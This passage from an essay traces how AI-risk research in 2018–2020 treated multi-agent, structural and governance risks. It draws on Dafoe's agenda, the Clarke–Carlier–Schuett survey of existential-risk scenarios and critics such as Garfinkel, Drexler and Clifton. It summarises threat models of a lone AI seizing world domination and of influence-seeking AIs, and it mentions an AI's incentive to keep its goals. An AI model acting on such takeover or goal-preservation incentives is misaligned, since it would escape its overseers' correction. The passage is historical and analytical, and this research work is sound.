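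This is good evidence that some people were studying multi-agent problems, but weaker evidence that anyone was working on multipolar risk. The researchers at MIRI were largely interested in the theory of how an agent should reason about others that can predict it, which they considered one of the foundations for building any reliable AI. The method is also hard to apply to modern systems, because a neural network consists of billions of learned numbers and nobody can yet prove much about what it will do. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2014 paper from this line of work only when they explain why an AI usually has an incentive to keep its goals. They describe an exception in which an AI changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

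The Foundational Research Institute, a small group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, came closer to studying the danger itself. In 2018 Tobias Baumann, who worked there, wrote about how an AI could protect itself from blackmail. Its designers could give it an extra goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing the manufacture of platinum spheres of a certain size. If the AI cares enough about this goal, a blackmailer's easiest threat is to make such a sphere. The AI may still give in, but carrying out the threat would produce a platinum sphere rather than a massacre. This research on conflict between powerful agents predates all four of the main texts.

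### Governance before the complaints

Dafoe had also published a research agenda before he criticised the division of risks into accidents and misuse. "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" came out in August 2018 through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. The dangers it lists are largely structural and include mass unemployment, inequality, a world market run by a few companies, stronger totalitarian governments, sudden shifts in national power, instability between nuclear states, and a race in which developers sacrifice safety.

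Anyone who followed governance research in early 2019 would have known that accidents and misuse weren't the only risks under discussion. But an agenda is mostly a list of work that people haven't done yet, and Dafoe thought scholars were paying the subject hardly any attention. The agenda is therefore evidence that researchers had already thought of other risks but, if Dafoe was right, had done little research on them.

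Some research on these risks existed by 2019. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that merely describing AI development as a race could make it more dangerous, and their paper won a prize at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. In 2019 Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri extended the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to ask how governments could use taxes and public contracts to make competition safer. Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae wrote about the risk of connecting machine learning to nuclear weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined whether attackers or defenders gain more as both sides invest in drones and cyberweapons. All these authors except Naudé and Dimitri had ties to research centres in Oxford or Cambridge.

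Funding was also moving toward governance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. MIRI spent about $6 million that year, and Russell's centre at Berkeley about $2 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for governance, because the $55 million was for several years and the Georgetown centre studied near-term questions of national security, not how humanity might lose control of AI. Still, Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded the centre if it had been concerned only with single misaligned machines.

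### What researchers believed in 2020

Papers and grants show what researchers worked on, but *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked them directly which disasters they expected. Of the 135 prominent researchers contacted in August 2020, most of them at safety and governance organisations, 75 (56%) replied.

They told respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

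- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. The survey labelled this "Superintelligence".
- Many AIs learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in his first.
- People fight a war that would not have become a catastrophe without AI.
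- Somebody deliberately misuses AI, other than in such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". Medians don't have to add up to 100%. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three scenarios with misaligned AI, the median total was 50%.

Researchers as a group therefore no longer considered a lone AI the most likely cause of disaster. They thought it about as likely as a war made worse by AI, the most clearly structural risk on the list. Kasirzadeh wrote in 2024 that the conventional discussion of existential risk from AI often neglects harms that build up gradually. But four years earlier, safety researchers had given Christiano's first story about the same probability as the sudden takeover. If discussion in 2024 still neglected gradual harm, it did not reflect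 what many specialists already believed.

Researchers disagreed strongly, although their average answers were nearly even. The mean answers for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%, close to the 17% that each would get from a respondent who knew nothing and divided 100% equally between the six options. But nearly two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and every option got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Most respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

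Clarke and colleagues add that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, nearly all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. If they are right, the amount of research on each scenario was badly out of proportion to how likely researchers thought it was. This is probably the best argument that there was a gap in research, because it doesn't depend on which disaster is most likely. But Clarke and colleagues asked researchers about their beliefs and did not measure how much scrutiny each scenario had received, so half of the comparison rests on their own judgement of the literature.

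The survey is an imperfect guide to views in 2019. The replies came 17 months after Christiano's post and two months after Critch and Krueger's report, so the texts we are trying to check may have changed some respondents' minds. The survey does offer some evidence about earlier views, since 69% of respondents said they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than in their first year in the field. That fits the complaint that newcomers used to learn mainly about the lone AI. But respondents had started in different years and had to remember what they once thought. Some may also have lowered their estimate only because they had heard of other disasters that might happen first, a possibility Clarke and colleagues mention.

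The survey's wording also caused problems. Clarke and colleagues later thought it had probably been a mistake to name one scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many. They also defined a catastrophe due to AI very broadly, to include any that people could have avoided by developing or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI could have prevented if anyone had built it. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases but hadn't said so, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Respondents who did count them may have given war a higher probability as a result.

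### The witnesses

Several other insiders criticised the field around 2019, but for different reasons. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Dafoe's centre, gave a talk in 2018 called "How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?" and returned to the subject in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His main worry was that people had accepted the classic arguments for AI risk without examining them closely enough. He and Clarke and colleagues can both be right, although their claims sound opposed, because the lone-AI scenario may have received more scrutiny than any other and still much less than such an influential argument needed.

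In January 2019 Eric Drexler, at the Future of Humanity Institute, published "Reframing Superintelligence", a very long report arguing that advanced AI would probably arrive as many specialised services, each doing a limited task, rather than as one agent with its own goals. Drexler was criticising how the field pictured advanced AI, and one can accept all of this criticism and still pay no attention to rivalry between companies.

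Everitt and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the two subjects overlap. A company may be able to build a safe tool with no goals, but the tool becomes more useful the more it is allowed to decide, so if several organisations are competing, one of them may well turn its tool into an agent. Everitt and colleagues add that a system made entirely of specialised tools might start to behave like an agent even if none of its parts is one.

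Jesse Clifton's complaint was closest to Critch and Krueger's. In December 2019 he published "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", a research agenda for the Foundational Research Institute, which soon renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. The agenda covers how powerful AI systems might bargain peacefully, make believable promises and avoid carrying out threats. Clifton, like Critch and Krueger, wanted technical work on situations involving several AIs, and he published an agenda for it before they did.

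These critics agreed that the field paid too much attention to a single, all-powerful agent, but they agreed much less about what was missing. Garfinkel wanted better arguments, Drexler wanted a more realistic account of software, Clifton wanted research on bargaining, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more attention to incentives. Their testimony is much stronger evidence that the field was narrow than that it had neglected any particular topic.

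These researchers are also less independent of one another than they appear in a list of names. Garfinkel, Drexler and Dafoe all worked at Bostrom's institute, and Dafoe had written about AI policy with Bostrom. Critch had worked at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Christiano had written a paper with Yudkowsky. Clarke and Carlier, who ran the survey with Schuett, had already written about Christiano's stories. Krueger commented on the survey, and Critch commented on Riedel and Deibel's database. People in such a small circle pick up one another's opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

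The same connections made them well informed. They had read the earlier work and knew its authors, so they can't have complained about neglect simply because they were unaware of earlier discussions, such as the one in *Superintelligence*. They also knew about unpublished work. Everitt and colleagues, for example, knew Drexler's main argument from private communication in 2017, more than a year before his report came out. Because MIRI also kept most of its results private, publications alone would have given a late and incomplete view of the field.

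Most of these researchers were also promoting new research, and even Clarke and colleagues concluded that people should study more scenarios. Their statements against their own interest therefore deserve more weight. For example, Christiano remarked that nothing in his post was new, and Critch rated problems involving several people as only slightly more neglected than others.

Everitt and colleagues had the least to gain from saying that these risks were neglected. They wrote before the complaints began, were reviewing technical work of the kind they did themselves, and mentioned the shortage of research on multi-agent systems and on societal consequences only in passing. However, their remarks are brief and cover only six agendas.
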